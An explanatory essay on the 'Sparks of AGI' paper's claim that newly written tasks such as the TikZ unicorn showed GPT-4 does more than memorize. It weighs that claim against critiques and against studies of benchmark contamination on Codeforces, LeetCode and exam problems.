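# The "Sparks of AGI" claim that newly written tasks ruled out memorization by GPT-4

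## What the paper argued and how it tested GPT-4

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI announced that month. They argued that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. By AGI they meant systems with broad abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, "at or above human-level", as quoted in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023). Much of their evidence came from tasks they had written, because GPT-4's training data might have included the questions in published tests, in which case correct answers would have been weak evidence of intelligence.

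### GPT-4 and the problem of contamination

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next token in a very large number of documents, then adjusted it using human ratings of its answers. The text and code a model learns from are its training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4's training data as a mix of public material, such as internet data, and material licensed from other providers, but OpenAI declined to give details of how it had put them together. The report gives September 2021 as the training cutoff, the date after which material is in principle absent from the training data, though a small amount of later text got in.

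Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed and mostly public sets of test questions. One of the best known, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 answered 86.4% correctly, compared with 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI also gave GPT-4 exams written for people, and it scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam.

Scores like these are hard to interpret if the training data contained the questions or close variants of them, a problem called contamination. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) defines it as exposure during training to examples "similar or identical" to those in the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations, and blog posts or teaching materials that walk through the solutions.

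If a hundred homework sites carry a puzzle about two trains and its solution, a model that solves the puzzle may have memorized the answer. It would then be reproducing stored material, perhaps with small changes. If the puzzle differs from everything in the training data, a right answer is a case of generalization. The answer looks the same either way, so it doesn't show which happened. The researcher Taylor Webb said in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* (2023) that many of the exams GPT-4 was tested on were almost certainly in its training data, so "we really can't conclude much of anything" from the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), called memorization "a spectrum", because a training set of this size will contain something close to most exam questions even where it lacks the exact one.

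OpenAI found that GPT-4's training data contained a minority of the exam problems used to test the model. For each exam, it reported the lower of two scores, one with those problems and one without. It also found that the training data accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a collection of around 200 tests organised by Google researchers, and it dropped that benchmark from its results.

### Why the authors wrote their own tasks

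Bubeck explained the decision on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), in an episode recorded the month the paper came out. He objected partly that exams designed for people don't check things that are true of every human candidate. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon questions it beat every human user of the practice website. But job interviews don't check whether a candidate can remember the previous day, which GPT-4 could not do.

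Bubeck distrusted machine-learning benchmarks because the team did not know what was in OpenAI's training data, and GPT-4 "might have seen everything". He gave the example of BIG-bench, whose makers had hidden a code in the files as a safeguard. "GPT-4 knows this code", he said, and he inferred that it had seen the whole collection. The code cannot establish that, since a model could learn it from a few of the files. OpenAI's own check had found only portions of BIG-bench in the training data, though even a partial leak is enough to make the score suspect.

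He also thought the benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4 and too rigid to measure the abilities that interested him most. For example, a film review can't be graded against a single correct answer.

So he preferred to ask "creative questions, difficult questions that you do not find" by searching online. A task written for one evaluation, rather than taken from a published test, is a bespoke task. The authors likened their approach to experimental psychology and chose topics that roughly covered the aptitudes in a 1994 definition of intelligence: reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas and learning quickly. Much of the evidence consists of a prompt, GPT-4's answer, often the older ChatGPT's answer for comparison, and the authors' judgement of what the difference meant.

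The comparison with psychology is imperfect. A psychologist can normally assume that a participant has not read the literature on the test. But the best-validated psychological tests are thoroughly documented, and so were probably available to GPT-4, as Michael Eisenstein noted in *A test of artificial intelligence* (2023), a feature in the journal *Nature*. The paper could safely adopt psychology's practice of testing subjects with new problems, but not its standard tests, which were no safer from memorization than benchmarks.

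### The unicorn and the missing horn

Microsoft, a close partner of OpenAI, gave a limited number of its staff access to GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022, months before the public release. The version Bubeck's team tested handled only text. Bubeck described the best-known experiment in the podcast and again on the radio programme This American Life (*Greetings, People Of Earth*, 2023). One night he wondered whether a system trained on words could draw. His young daughter loved unicorns, so he asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for drawing pictures with code in LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use.

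GPT-4 wrote the code, and Bubeck ran it. The picture was crude, with an oval body, four rectangles for legs, little squares for hooves, a mane, an oval head, and a small yellow triangle on top for the horn. Bubeck was struck that it contained the parts that make something a unicorn. He was also "pretty sure" that nobody had posted a TikZ unicorn online, because he saw no reason for anyone to draw one in a mathematical language.

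His colleague Ece Kamar did not accept this at first. She recalled thinking, "I'm sure there's just a pink unicorn somewhere that it's memorizing." The follow-up experiment answered her suspicion. By This American Life's account, it went like this:

1. The researchers took the code that GPT-4 had written and deleted the part that drew the horn.
2. They turned the figure round so that it faced the opposite way.
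3. They pasted the altered code into a new session. GPT-4 kept nothing from one session to the next, so it no longer had the original code in front of it.
4. They told GPT-4 that the code was for a unicorn but that the horn was missing, and asked it to add one.
5. GPT-4 returned code that put the horn on the head.

GPT-4 received lines of code, not a picture. To draw the horn correctly, it had to identify which shape was the head, work out where the horn belonged and at what angle, and write that into the program. Eisenstein describes the task similarly and adds that the researchers had "heavily modified" the code.

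This is decent evidence against the simplest form of Kamar's suspicion. A model that could only reproduce a stored drawing would have put the horn at its old coordinates, which no longer matched a figure facing the other way. The experiment does not rule out that a TikZ unicorn existed on the internet, but it makes that question less important, because even if GPT-4 had copied the first drawing, the researchers made the altered version themselves.

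"Sparks of AGI" concluded that the result "demonstrates that GPT-4 can 'see' despite being a pure language model". Bubeck went further, telling Eisenstein, "To me, this is undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems."

### Other tasks

Another task was to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. ChatGPT suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, putting the laptop on the eggs, and finishing with the bottle and the nail. Bubeck was confident that this answer was not online either.

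The team also asked GPT-4 for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. *Understanding AI* (2024) reports that GPT-4 could then rewrite its answer in another poetic style, such as Shakespeare's. Only the combination of proof and verse was new, since the proof is more than two thousand years old and appears in many textbooks, and the training data must have included a lot of rhyming verse.

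Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, tried a question about two people and a cat. John puts the cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves it to a box while John is away, and then both return. GPT-4 correctly answered that John would expect the cat to be in the basket and Mark would expect it to be in the box. It added that the box and the basket "think nothing since they are not sentient". Psychologists have used questions of this type for decades to test whether children can keep track of another person's false belief, so the cat question is a weaker example of a new task than the eggs or the altered unicorn.

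### The argument in three steps

The reasoning that connects these tasks to a conclusion about GPT-4 has two premises:

1. Tasks written for the occasion were not in the training data.
2. Success on such tasks cannot come from memorization.
3. So GPT-4 does more than memorize.

"Sparks of AGI" comes closest to stating the full argument in a passage about programming. The task was to write Python code for an unusual optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal values during training. The paper says that this optimizer "does not exist in the literature or on the internet", and that the models therefore "cannot have it memorized" and "must instead compose the concepts correctly".

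The two premises need different kinds of support. The first, that the tasks were not in GPT-4's training data, is a factual claim about data that OpenAI kept secret. "Sparks of AGI" relied mainly on the originality of its tasks to support this claim, though for coding it also used recent problems from the practice site LeetCode. The second premise is that success on a new task cannot come from memorization. If "memorization" includes adapting a stored solution to a slightly different problem, this can be false even when the first premise is true. In the rhyming proof, for example, GPT-4 could have recalled all the mathematics even if nobody had written that exact poem before.

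The conclusion that GPT-4 did more than memorize is also more modest than the statements around it. A system could do more than memorize without reasoning in any demanding sense, and it could reason about some things and still fall well short of general intelligence.

### What the authors conceded

In Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times article, Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, criticized the paper as closer to a PR pitch than to research. He said the authors "literally acknowledge" in the introduction that their approach is "subjective and informal" and may not meet the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. This acknowledgment also shows that they did not present their tasks as a controlled test that could exclude every other explanation.

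"Sparks of AGI" also qualified its claim about AGI. According to passages quoted by the technology site The Decoder, the claim did not mean that GPT-4 was perfect, that it came close to doing everything a human can do, or that it had goals of its own. The paper described GPT-4's patterns of intelligence as "decidedly not human-like".

Bubeck acknowledged that GPT-4 made mistakes in simple addition, planned badly, and stated falsehoods with confidence, such as the wrong location for a McDonald's at Seattle's airport. In the Microsoft Research podcast, he described giving GPT-4 a short sum and asking which single digit to change so that the result would change in a given way, a task that requires trying several options before answering. GPT-4 named a wrong digit more or less at random, then made further errors defending its answer. Bubeck also said that GPT-4 lacked memory between sessions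 and could not easily learn new concepts, so he accepted only a "lowercase" version of the term AGI. These limitations are a substantial gap because the paper's own definition includes learning from experience.

These failures do not contradict the conclusion that GPT-4 does more than memorize, because one real case of generalization would be enough to establish it, however many sums GPT-4 got wrong. The failures are stronger evidence against the claim of general intelligence, which depends on breadth.

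The popular version of the argument, that newly written tasks "ruled out" memorization by GPT-4, is stronger than the paper's case as a whole. It extends the authors' unqualified conclusion about one optimizer to every task and omits their admission that the method was informal. But it has some basis in the authors' own words. They wrote "cannot have it memorized", and in the podcast Bubeck said of the unicorn that "we're sure that it really drew the unicorn by itself".

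## Could anyone check that the tasks were new?

The first premise, that the tasks were not in GPT-4's training data, sounds like a single claim, but a task can be new in at least three senses:

- The exact prompt is absent from the training data.
- No close variant is present either, such as the same problem with different names or numbers.
- The whole kind of task is absent.

Writing a prompt yourself makes the first very likely, because there are so many ways to phrase even a short request, but it doesn't establish the other two. If a teacher changes the trains in a textbook problem to ferries, the new version has never been printed before, but a pupil who remembers the original will still be able to solve it.

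Memorization includes reproducing stored material with small changes, so new wording alone would not show that GPT-4 does more than memorize. "Sparks of AGI" needed tasks for which the training data held nothing close enough to adapt. The tasks did not have to be of an entirely unfamiliar kind, though that would have been more impressive. It is also unclear what would count as an unfamiliar kind of task. The same experiment can be described as adding a missing part to a program, which is routine, or as adding a horn to a reversed TikZ unicorn, which is presumably very rare.

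To guard against memorization, Bubeck preferred questions that he could not find by searching online. A search is a decent check for matching wording, but it can miss a page that solves the same problem in different terms. GPT-4's training data also included licensed material that may not be on the open web. A person may also misjudge which texts would help a model. Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, told Eisenstein that machines can use "very subtle statistical associations" in language that people would never notice.

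### A familiar proof in verse

The textbook argument behind GPT-4's rhyming proof, that there are infinitely many primes, is short:

1. Suppose that a finite list p₁, p₂, …, pₙ contains every prime.
2. Multiply them all together and add one, to get N = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ + 1.
3. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides N.
4. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so N has one that the list lacks. The list was therefore incomplete.

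If the list is 2, 3 and 5, for example, N is 31, which is a prime missing from the list.

A model that had stored this argument still had to keep the steps in order while finding rhymes. The poem's wording was probably new, and the poem as a whole may have had no close variant if nobody had put the proof into verse before, but only a search of the training data could settle that. Even if a search found no close variant, that would be little evidence that GPT-4 could find proofs, though it would be some evidence that it could recast familiar content in a new form. A rhyming proof of an unfamiliar theorem would have been a better test of its mathematical ability.

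### Ducks with horns

People dispute whether the unicorn task was new. Bubeck was confident that it was, but he was guessing that nobody would have a reason to draw a unicorn in TikZ.

According to an essay by Benjamin Roland, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell objected in a Twitter thread that the internet had plenty of TikZ examples of fantasy animals, and that GPT-4's training data must have included them. Roland paraphrases the thread without quoting it, so the exact claim, including the "must", may be partly his.

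At least one piece of existing public LaTeX code comes very close to drawing a unicorn. In August 2017 TeX Live, a widely used collection of LaTeX software, gained a package for drawing rubber ducks. The log entry by karl (2017), in *texlive[44943] Master* reproduces the code, which has separate, labelled sections for the duck's body, head, bill and eyes, plus optional hats, hair and glasses. An option called "unicorn" draws a tilted triangular horn on the duck's head, and the manual illustrates it with a pink duck. Ece Kamar's guess that GPT-4 had memorized a pink unicorn from somewhere was therefore not so far-fetched.

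People draw silly things in mathematical languages because they enjoy it. The package's developer, samcarter, thanks another user for pointing out the "overwhelming need" for it. The next year samcarter released a second package, which included a bear, a penguin, an owl and a sloth. CTAN (2018), the archive that distributes LaTeX packages, announced it as a collection of "cute little animals" in TikZ. Both packages came out years before GPT-4's training cutoff.

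This undermines Bubeck's reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 trained on either package, let alone copied one. GPT-4's unicorn had four legs, unlike the duck, which has none. The claim that GPT-4 "must" have seen such drawings is also only a plausible guess, because the training data is secret.

The missing-horn experiment partly answers the objection, since Bubeck's team made the altered figure themselves. Copying the duck's horn would have worked only by luck, because its coordinates fit the duck's head.

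The experiment cannot rule out less direct help from the training data. Drawings like the horned duck could have taught GPT-4 that a horn is a small triangle attached to the shape that serves as a head. If the altered code still had labels such as "head", the task would have been even easier.

Roland argues that correcting LaTeX code is not qualitatively different from correcting a badly formed sentence. On this view, GPT-4 had learned to map words for a mythical animal to code for a picture, and there is no need to say that it could "see". This is a fair objection to the stronger claims about the experiment, including Bubeck's statement on the Microsoft Research podcast that GPT-4 "really understands what is a unicorn". But a program that corrects a sentence nobody has written before is doing more than reproducing a stored one, so Roland's comparison does little to weaken the modest conclusion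 that GPT-4 does more than memorize. The essay's complaint about measurement seems stronger to me than its comparison with grammar.

"Sparks of AGI" does not quantify GPT-4's ability to draw in code, and Roland asks how the model would have done on other prompts that were supposedly just as unfamiliar. Placing a unicorn's horn correctly once doesn't show how often GPT-4 would have succeeded.

### The secrecy objection

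Other critics objected more to the secrecy around the model than to particular tasks. The day after the paper came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that its core claim, that GPT-4 had attained a form of general intelligence, "literally cannot be tested with serious scrutiny", because scientists had no access to the training data. He said readers had to take everything "on faith", but he did not say that the unicorn or any other task was in the data.

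Marcus also passed on a warning from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data. If so, a new puzzle that a researcher typed into GPT-4 might end up in the next version's training data, and a later success on it would no longer show that the model could handle new cases. This matters more for anyone repeating the experiments than for the original ones, since Microsoft's researchers had access to GPT-4 months before the public did.

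The unicorn task soon stopped being new. Prompting Guide's *Drawing TiKZ Diagram* now offers "Draw a unicorn in TiKZ" as a sample prompt, with code for sending it to GPT-4. In *Unicorn Test*, a programmer called brsolo gives nearly the same prompt to models that anyone can download and publishes the drawings. According to the project's description, "This is not a good test", but it may beat the alternatives because it is too silly for anyone to game deliberately. Even without deliberate gaming, recent web pages used to train a model could include both the prompt and a set of answers.

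Melanie Mitchell objected, as Eisenstein reports it, that the experiments "are not reproducible". It was unclear exactly which version of GPT-4 the team had tested, or how OpenAI had trained it. Reproducibility is a separate problem from novelty. If outsiders could have run the missing-horn test a hundred times, they would have learned how often GPT-4 got it right, and so whether the published answer was typical, but nothing about what was in the training data. A complete copy of that data could have settled whether the task was new.

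José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher at the Polytechnic University of Valencia who worked on BIG-bench, said researchers had no clear sense of what developers had included in or left out of the training data for GPT-4 and many other advanced systems. Samuel Bowman of New York University said test writers therefore have to be "super-creative" and find tasks that "look unlike anything on the Internet", and should still take the results "with a grain of salt". But he also saw "glimmers of evidence" that the models represent objects and people in a way far removed from the language used to describe them.

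### What OpenAI has disclosed

Outsiders had faced a milder version of this problem with GPT-3. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) described how outsiders had reconstructed a set of web pages that OpenAI used as a standard for filtering GPT-3's data. He wrote that he had "no idea" whether OpenAI had filtered out some of the content he saw, and added, "Neither do you." He also doubted that competition and safety were the only reasons for OpenAI's secrecy, since hiding the training data makes it harder for people to sue over the use of their work.

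OpenAI has since released at least one further detail about GPT-4. Willison (2024) quotes a December 2023 OpenAI paper, which says that GPT-4's pretraining data (the text for the first, next-word stage of training) included chess games written out move by move. OpenAI used only games by players rated at least 1800, roughly the level of a strong club player. The disclosure shows how an outsider could misjudge what was in the training data, though it has no bearing on the unicorn or poem tasks. Someone impressed by GPT-4's chess might have assumed that it had picked up the game from scattered web pages, when OpenAI had selected games by good players.

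OpenAI was therefore the only party in a position to check the first premise properly. Even Bubeck's own team could not.

### Who has to prove what

The secrecy also prevents critics outside OpenAI from showing that a given task was in the training data. If Marcus is right, nobody has proven that the tasks were new to GPT-4, but they may have been.

It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on whoever makes the stronger claim. "Sparks of AGI" says that models "cannot have it memorized" about the unusual optimizer, and that claim needs more support than a failure to find the optimizer online. Microsoft's researchers were also better placed than outsiders to ask OpenAI to search the training data. But a critic who asserts that GPT-4 copied its answers also needs evidence, and the mere possibility that the answers were in the data is not enough.

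How much evidence to demand also depends on what "new" means. Hardly any of these tasks were new in kind. The exact wording of the egg-stacking request was probably absent from the training data, and nobody needs to search the data to accept that. It is less safe to assume that close variants were absent, because a larger collection of text is more likely to contain something similar, and the horned duck shows how easily a confident guess can miss it.

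Researchers can partly control for memorization without seeing the training data by inventing part of the problem after training, as Bubeck's team did when they altered the unicorn. This doesn't prove that no similar problem existed, but it makes a stored answer less useful. Some critics therefore overstated the opposite case. Roland, for example, says that one cannot assess true learning in OpenAI's models, which may have been trained on the whole internet.

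Researchers can also avoid the secrecy by using different models. Eisenstein describes researchers who train small models on text they have chosen themselves, so they can leave out anything resembling the test and be sure that a task is new in whichever sense they care about. But the results may not apply to GPT-4. OpenAI has not published its design, so a small model can only approximate it, and a skill the small model lacks might still appear in a much larger one.

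### Why nobody can rerun the tests

Bubeck's team tested an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was still developing. Outsiders could try the experiments only on later versions, and some researchers reported large differences in performance between versions. Marcus told Eisenstein that the way companies handled these models was "a disaster for science".

Even the later versions are no longer generally available. Developers used GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, which lets programs send requests to a model. According to OpenAI's retirement schedule, *Deprecations*, access to gpt-4-0314, named after GPT-4's release date, ended on March 26, 2026. The remaining version, gpt-4-0613, and the general name "gpt-4" were due to shut down on October 23, 2026. An email to developers, which a user posted on OpenAI's forum as *Deprecation notice* (2026), gave the same date for gpt-4-0613. By November, OpenAI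 no longer listed GPT-4 among its upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the withdrawal having happened as planned.

There are two possible exceptions. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. When the company retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) "on a special hard drive" for future historians, according to LatestLY. With the weights of the early version that Microsoft used, historians could repeat the missing-horn test and count the successes, but Altman did not say whether OpenAI had kept that version.

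Access to GPT-4's weights would not provide a readable copy of its training data. To show whether the data contained a TikZ unicorn, OpenAI would need to search them, if it still has them, and publish what it found. It would not need to run GPT-4.

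## Looking for contamination without the training data

Outsiders cannot search GPT-4's training data, but they can look for traces of it in GPT-4's answers. One method, a date split, compares scores on problems published before and after the training cutoff. Another is to give the model half of a published question and see whether it supplies the rest. Both methods need a published test, so they reveal more about the benchmarks that Bubeck distrusted than about the tasks he wrote instead.

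### Old and new contest problems

Codeforces runs online programming contests. A solution to a problem is a program that gives the right output on a set of test inputs. In March 2023 Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because if GPT-4 had been equally likely to solve any of the 20 problems, the chance that its ten successes would all be older problems is 1 in 184,756.

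In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed down the date by testing GPT-4 on problems from different points in 2021. It regularly solved easy problems from before September 5 but none from after September 12, which matches its official training cutoff. Given only a problem's title, GPT-4 replied with a link to the contest it came from. GPT-4 could not browse the internet, so it must have stored the link. This shows that it had trained on pages about the contest, but not that it had stored the solutions.

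Two larger studies followed that year. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Manley Roberts and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They also used Project Euler, a site with mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, as a stand-in for the number of copies in the training data. They estimated how this count and the problem's difficulty each affected GPT-4's success.

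GPT-4 did better on problems with more copies on GitHub, but only if the problems predated the cutoff. For these earlier problems on Codeforces, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of copies multiplied the odds of passing a test by 1.045, which would move a 50% pass rate to about 51%. On Project Euler the multiplier was 1.478, which would move 50% to about 60%. For Codeforces problems from after the cutoff it was 1.000, meaning no effect.

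This is better evidence than a plain drop in scores. If popular problems were just easier in some way that the ratings miss, their popularity should have predicted success after the cutoff too. The comparison is weakened, though, because newer problems have had less time to accumulate copies. The Project Euler results after the cutoff also can't show whether popularity mattered, because GPT-4 solved none of the 72 newer puzzles. Its successes on the older puzzles look suspicious because it had to give the final number without running a program, which is hard to do for many of these puzzles unless you already know the answer.

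Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, had GPT-4 write programs for 4,957 Codeforces problems and submitted the programs to the site's automatic judge. They measured how often a single attempt succeeded and how often at least one of five did.

| Difficulty | One attempt, up to September 2021 | One attempt, from October 2021 | Any of five, up to September 2021 | Any of five, from October 2021 |
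|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81.4% | 11.7% | 94.0% | 20.1% |
| Medium | 43.7% | 0% | 69.0% | 3.1% |
| Hard | 11.4% | 0% | 21.2% | 0.9% |

He's zero out of ten is consistent with the larger sample. A model that solves 11.7% of new easy problems would still fail ten in a row about 29% of the time. GPT-4 could solve some new contest problems, but far fewer than its scores on old ones suggested. In 2022 and 2023, about 90% of its errors were wrong answers on the first test, which is usually the worked example printed in the problem.

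### Were the newer problems just harder?

Scores could also fall because the problems became harder, and there is some evidence that they did. Roberts and colleagues found that the typical example input on Codeforces grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it, and they treat longer inputs as a rough sign of difficulty. Huang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-Coder, a 2023 model that had probably trained on problems from well after September 2021. It still scored lower on easy problems published after that date, 12.5% compared with 22.7% on earlier ones.

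But difficulty probably explains only part of GPT-4's drop. Over the same two periods, GPT-4 fell from 73.2% to 11.5%, whereas a drop proportional to DeepSeek-Coder's would have left it at about 40%. Codeforces also rates each problem by how contestants did during the contest, and GPT-4's scores fell at every rating where it had been solving problems. Contestants may have improved over the years, which makes the ratings an imperfect control, but that would not cause a drop within about a week, like the one Narayanan and Kapoor found.

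Later models provide the best evidence on this point. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 612 problems from contests held between May 2023 and August 2024 and tested 52 models. On problems from LeetCode, a practice site, scores dropped sharply for several models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and DeepSeek. Each drop came close to the model's own cutoff or release date, whereas a general rise in difficulty should have lowered all the scores at the same time.

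Huang's team also produced the effect deliberately by training DeepSeek-Coder and another open model, CodeLlama, on about 7,000 problems from before 2017, with roughly ten solutions to each. The models then did much better on problems from before 2017 and no better on recent ones.

Roberts and colleagues found that even on problems released after the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on easier ones than on harder ones, as a human programmer would. They take this as evidence that memorization influenced its performance but did not fully determine it.

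### The fresh LeetCode problems

GPT-4 succeeded in the mock job interviews on LeetCode problems it might have already seen. "Sparks of AGI" also tested it on "fresh questions", 100 LeetCode problems posted after October 8, 2022. The paper said this date was after GPT-4's pretraining period, and it is more than a year after the official cutoff. According to one reader's summary, GPT-4 performed at or above human level on these problems.

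The objection to this test is that a problem may have existed before it appeared on LeetCode. LeetCode does not select problems for novelty. Users post questions from their job interviews on the site's discussion board, and the site may later turn these into official problems. A problem dated November 2022 could therefore have circulated in nearly the same words for years before then.

Codeforces is less open to this objection, because experts write its problems for contests. Huang and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that anyone could find similar content online before a contest ends. GPT-4 did much worse on Codeforces than on LeetCode, which counts against the claim in "Sparks of AGI", since Codeforces problems are more reliably new. But Jain and colleagues also found Codeforces problems considerably harder than LeetCode's.

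The LiveCodeBench results weaken the objection a little. If most new LeetCode problems had circulated widely in advance, models should not have done so much worse on those posted after their cutoffs. But these were contest problems, and questions that users pass on from interviews may have circulated widely before they were posted.

The LeetCode test is still better evidence of novelty than a web search that finds no match. It makes exact copies of the problems less likely to be in the training data, but it can't rule out earlier versions of them.

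### Searching for matching text

OpenAI could search the training data, so it did not need to infer contamination from dates. To check its exam questions, it removed all spaces and symbols and picked three random 50-character strings from each question. If any of the three appeared in the training data, it counted the question as contaminated.

Fifty characters without spaces is about ten English words, so a train puzzle rewritten about ferries might not share any run of text that long with the original. Narayanan and Kapoor called the method "brittle" for this reason.

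They suggested measuring how similar two questions are in meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. This would catch more reworded questions, but any two bar exam questions resemble each other to some extent, so somebody would have to decide how similar is too similar. They concede that there is no objective answer.

Cost is another obstacle. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, argue that developers stick to simple matching because training sets often exceed a trillion tokens, and a more thorough check is expensive and doesn't improve the model. They compare a contaminated model to a student who gets help before an exam. The student might get the actual questions, with or without answers, the same questions reworded, or just a tip that most of the answers are C. Text matching is designed to find the actual questions and can easily miss the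 other kinds of help.

### Asking GPT-4 to finish the question

Outsiders can try a version of text matching without the training data, by checking whether the model can reproduce a test from memory. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, did this for practice materials from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Two of them, Harsha Nori and Eric Horvitz, were also authors of "Sparks of AGI". Their test, called MELD, works as follows:

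1. Split a question in half and give GPT-4 the first half.
2. Have it generate a continuation as long as the missing half, choosing the most probable token at each step.
3. Count the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the continuation into the real second half. This is the Levenshtein distance.
4. Convert the distance into a similarity score, equal to 1 minus the distance divided by its maximum possible value. A score of at least 0.95 counts as a near-exact match.

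GPT-4 reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a public reading benchmark, with 99% overlap 17% of the time, but its overlap on the medical materials never reached 50%. The medical questions were also behind a paywall, which is a separate reason to think they weren't in the training data.

Nori and colleagues describe MELD as having "high precision but unknown recall". A match is good evidence of contamination, because a model is very unlikely to guess half a question almost letter for letter, but nobody knows how many contaminated questions the test misses. The SQuAD figure suggests that it could miss many. If the whole benchmark was in the training data, GPT-4 failed to reproduce 83% of it that accurately. A model could also remember the answer to a question without remembering its wording.

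### A new exam

In *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023), Arora, Singh and Mausam combined several of these methods. Their benchmark, JEEBench, has 515 physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the 2016 to 2023 entrance exams for India's leading engineering institutes. They gave GPT-4 the beginnings of 50 questions, and it never filled in details it could not have guessed, such as the numbers or the answer options. They also searched a 2023 index of web pages for sites with worked solutions, and found solutions to 30 of the problems, just under 6%.

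The 6% doesn't measure what was in GPT-4's training data, because the index dates from after GPT-4's cutoff, and even a page that existed earlier may not have been used in training. Removing these 30 questions lowered GPT-4's score only slightly, from 0.350 to 0.347 on a scale where 1 is full marks.

The comparison with new questions is more useful. The 2023 exam came out in June, after OpenAI had released the tested version of GPT-4, so the exam's questions could not have been in the training data. Using the majority answer from eight attempts, GPT-4 scored 0.338 on that exam and 0.396 on exams from other years. Random guessing would score about 0.105 on the whole benchmark. Arora and colleagues conclude that contamination was low.

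This split is less clean than the Codeforces ones, because the "other years" include 2022, which also came after the cutoff, and some exams were easier than others. Still, GPT-4's score fell by only about 15% on the new exam, compared with 86% on new easy Codeforces problems. Contamination seems to have inflated some scores greatly and others hardly at all, so a large drop on one benchmark does not show how much GPT-4 relied on memory on others.

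### How reliable are the detectors?

Researchers have proposed many other ways to detect contamination. Some check whether a model assigns a text an unusually high probability, or whether its answers vary unusually little between attempts. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers and found that the methods rested on eight kinds of assumption. Six can fail in practice, and the other two depend on conditions so specific that they are hard to evaluate.

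Fu and colleagues tested three of the assumptions on models whose training data is public, so they could check which texts the models had been trained on. They measured how often a detector ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it. Guessing would score 50%. On text from pretraining, the detectors averaged about 49% to 53%. The detectors sometimes did far better on text from fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training, and one method reached 99.4% on a set of medical texts.

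A detector can also appear to work for the wrong reason. When the seen and unseen texts came from different fields, the probability-based test mostly detected the difference between the fields. Comparing old material with new carries a similar risk, because language and subject matter change over time.

These failures concern individual texts and don't undermine the Codeforces results, which rest on thousands of problems and a sharp change in average scores. They do mean that finding no sign of contamination for a single question is weak evidence that the model never saw it.

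### Reworded questions

More recent work has focused on contamination by reworded questions, which simple matching misses. In *DVD*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite problems from two benchmarks by replacing names and objects, moving the problem to a new setting, changing the numbers, or reorganizing the text. They then trained open models on the rewritten problems alone and tested them on the originals. The models' scores rose considerably, and the usual contamination detectors gave inconsistent results, in some cases no better than chance.

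Liang's team proposed a detector of their own. It collects several answers to the same question, with some randomness in each. For every answer, it adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the k least likely tokens and divides by the answer's length, T:

D = (1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ)

It then measures how much D varies between answers. The idea is that a contaminated model sometimes reproduces a stored solution and sometimes writes a new one, so D varies more than it would if every solution were new. This method outperformed the older detectors. However, the team excluded closed models because they had to contaminate each model themselves to know whether a detector was right, so it is unclear how well the method would have worked on GPT-4.

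It is debatable how much of this is memorization. If a model has trained on the same problem with different numbers, copying the old answer will usually give the wrong result. To answer correctly, the model has to carry over at least part of the method, which is closer to what a student does with practice questions.

Xu and colleagues use the term even more broadly. They trained a small model on news articles and research papers about fake news, and its score on a benchmark for spotting false statements rose from 14.6% to 22.3%, though the material contained none of the test questions. They count this as the mildest level of contamination, but by that standard almost any successful training would count. The model also started below the 17% that random guessing would get if the benchmark's six labels were equally common, so it may simply have learned how to approach the task.

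### Could these methods detect a copied unicorn?

The Codeforces results show that Bubeck was right to distrust benchmarks, because GPT-4's scores on older problems were a very poor guide to how it would do on new ones. But the results do not show that his team's own tasks were contaminated too. Contest problems have public solutions, often in many copies, and GPT-4 did better on the problems with more copies. Nobody has found copies of the egg-stacking request or the altered unicorn code that were published before the experiments.

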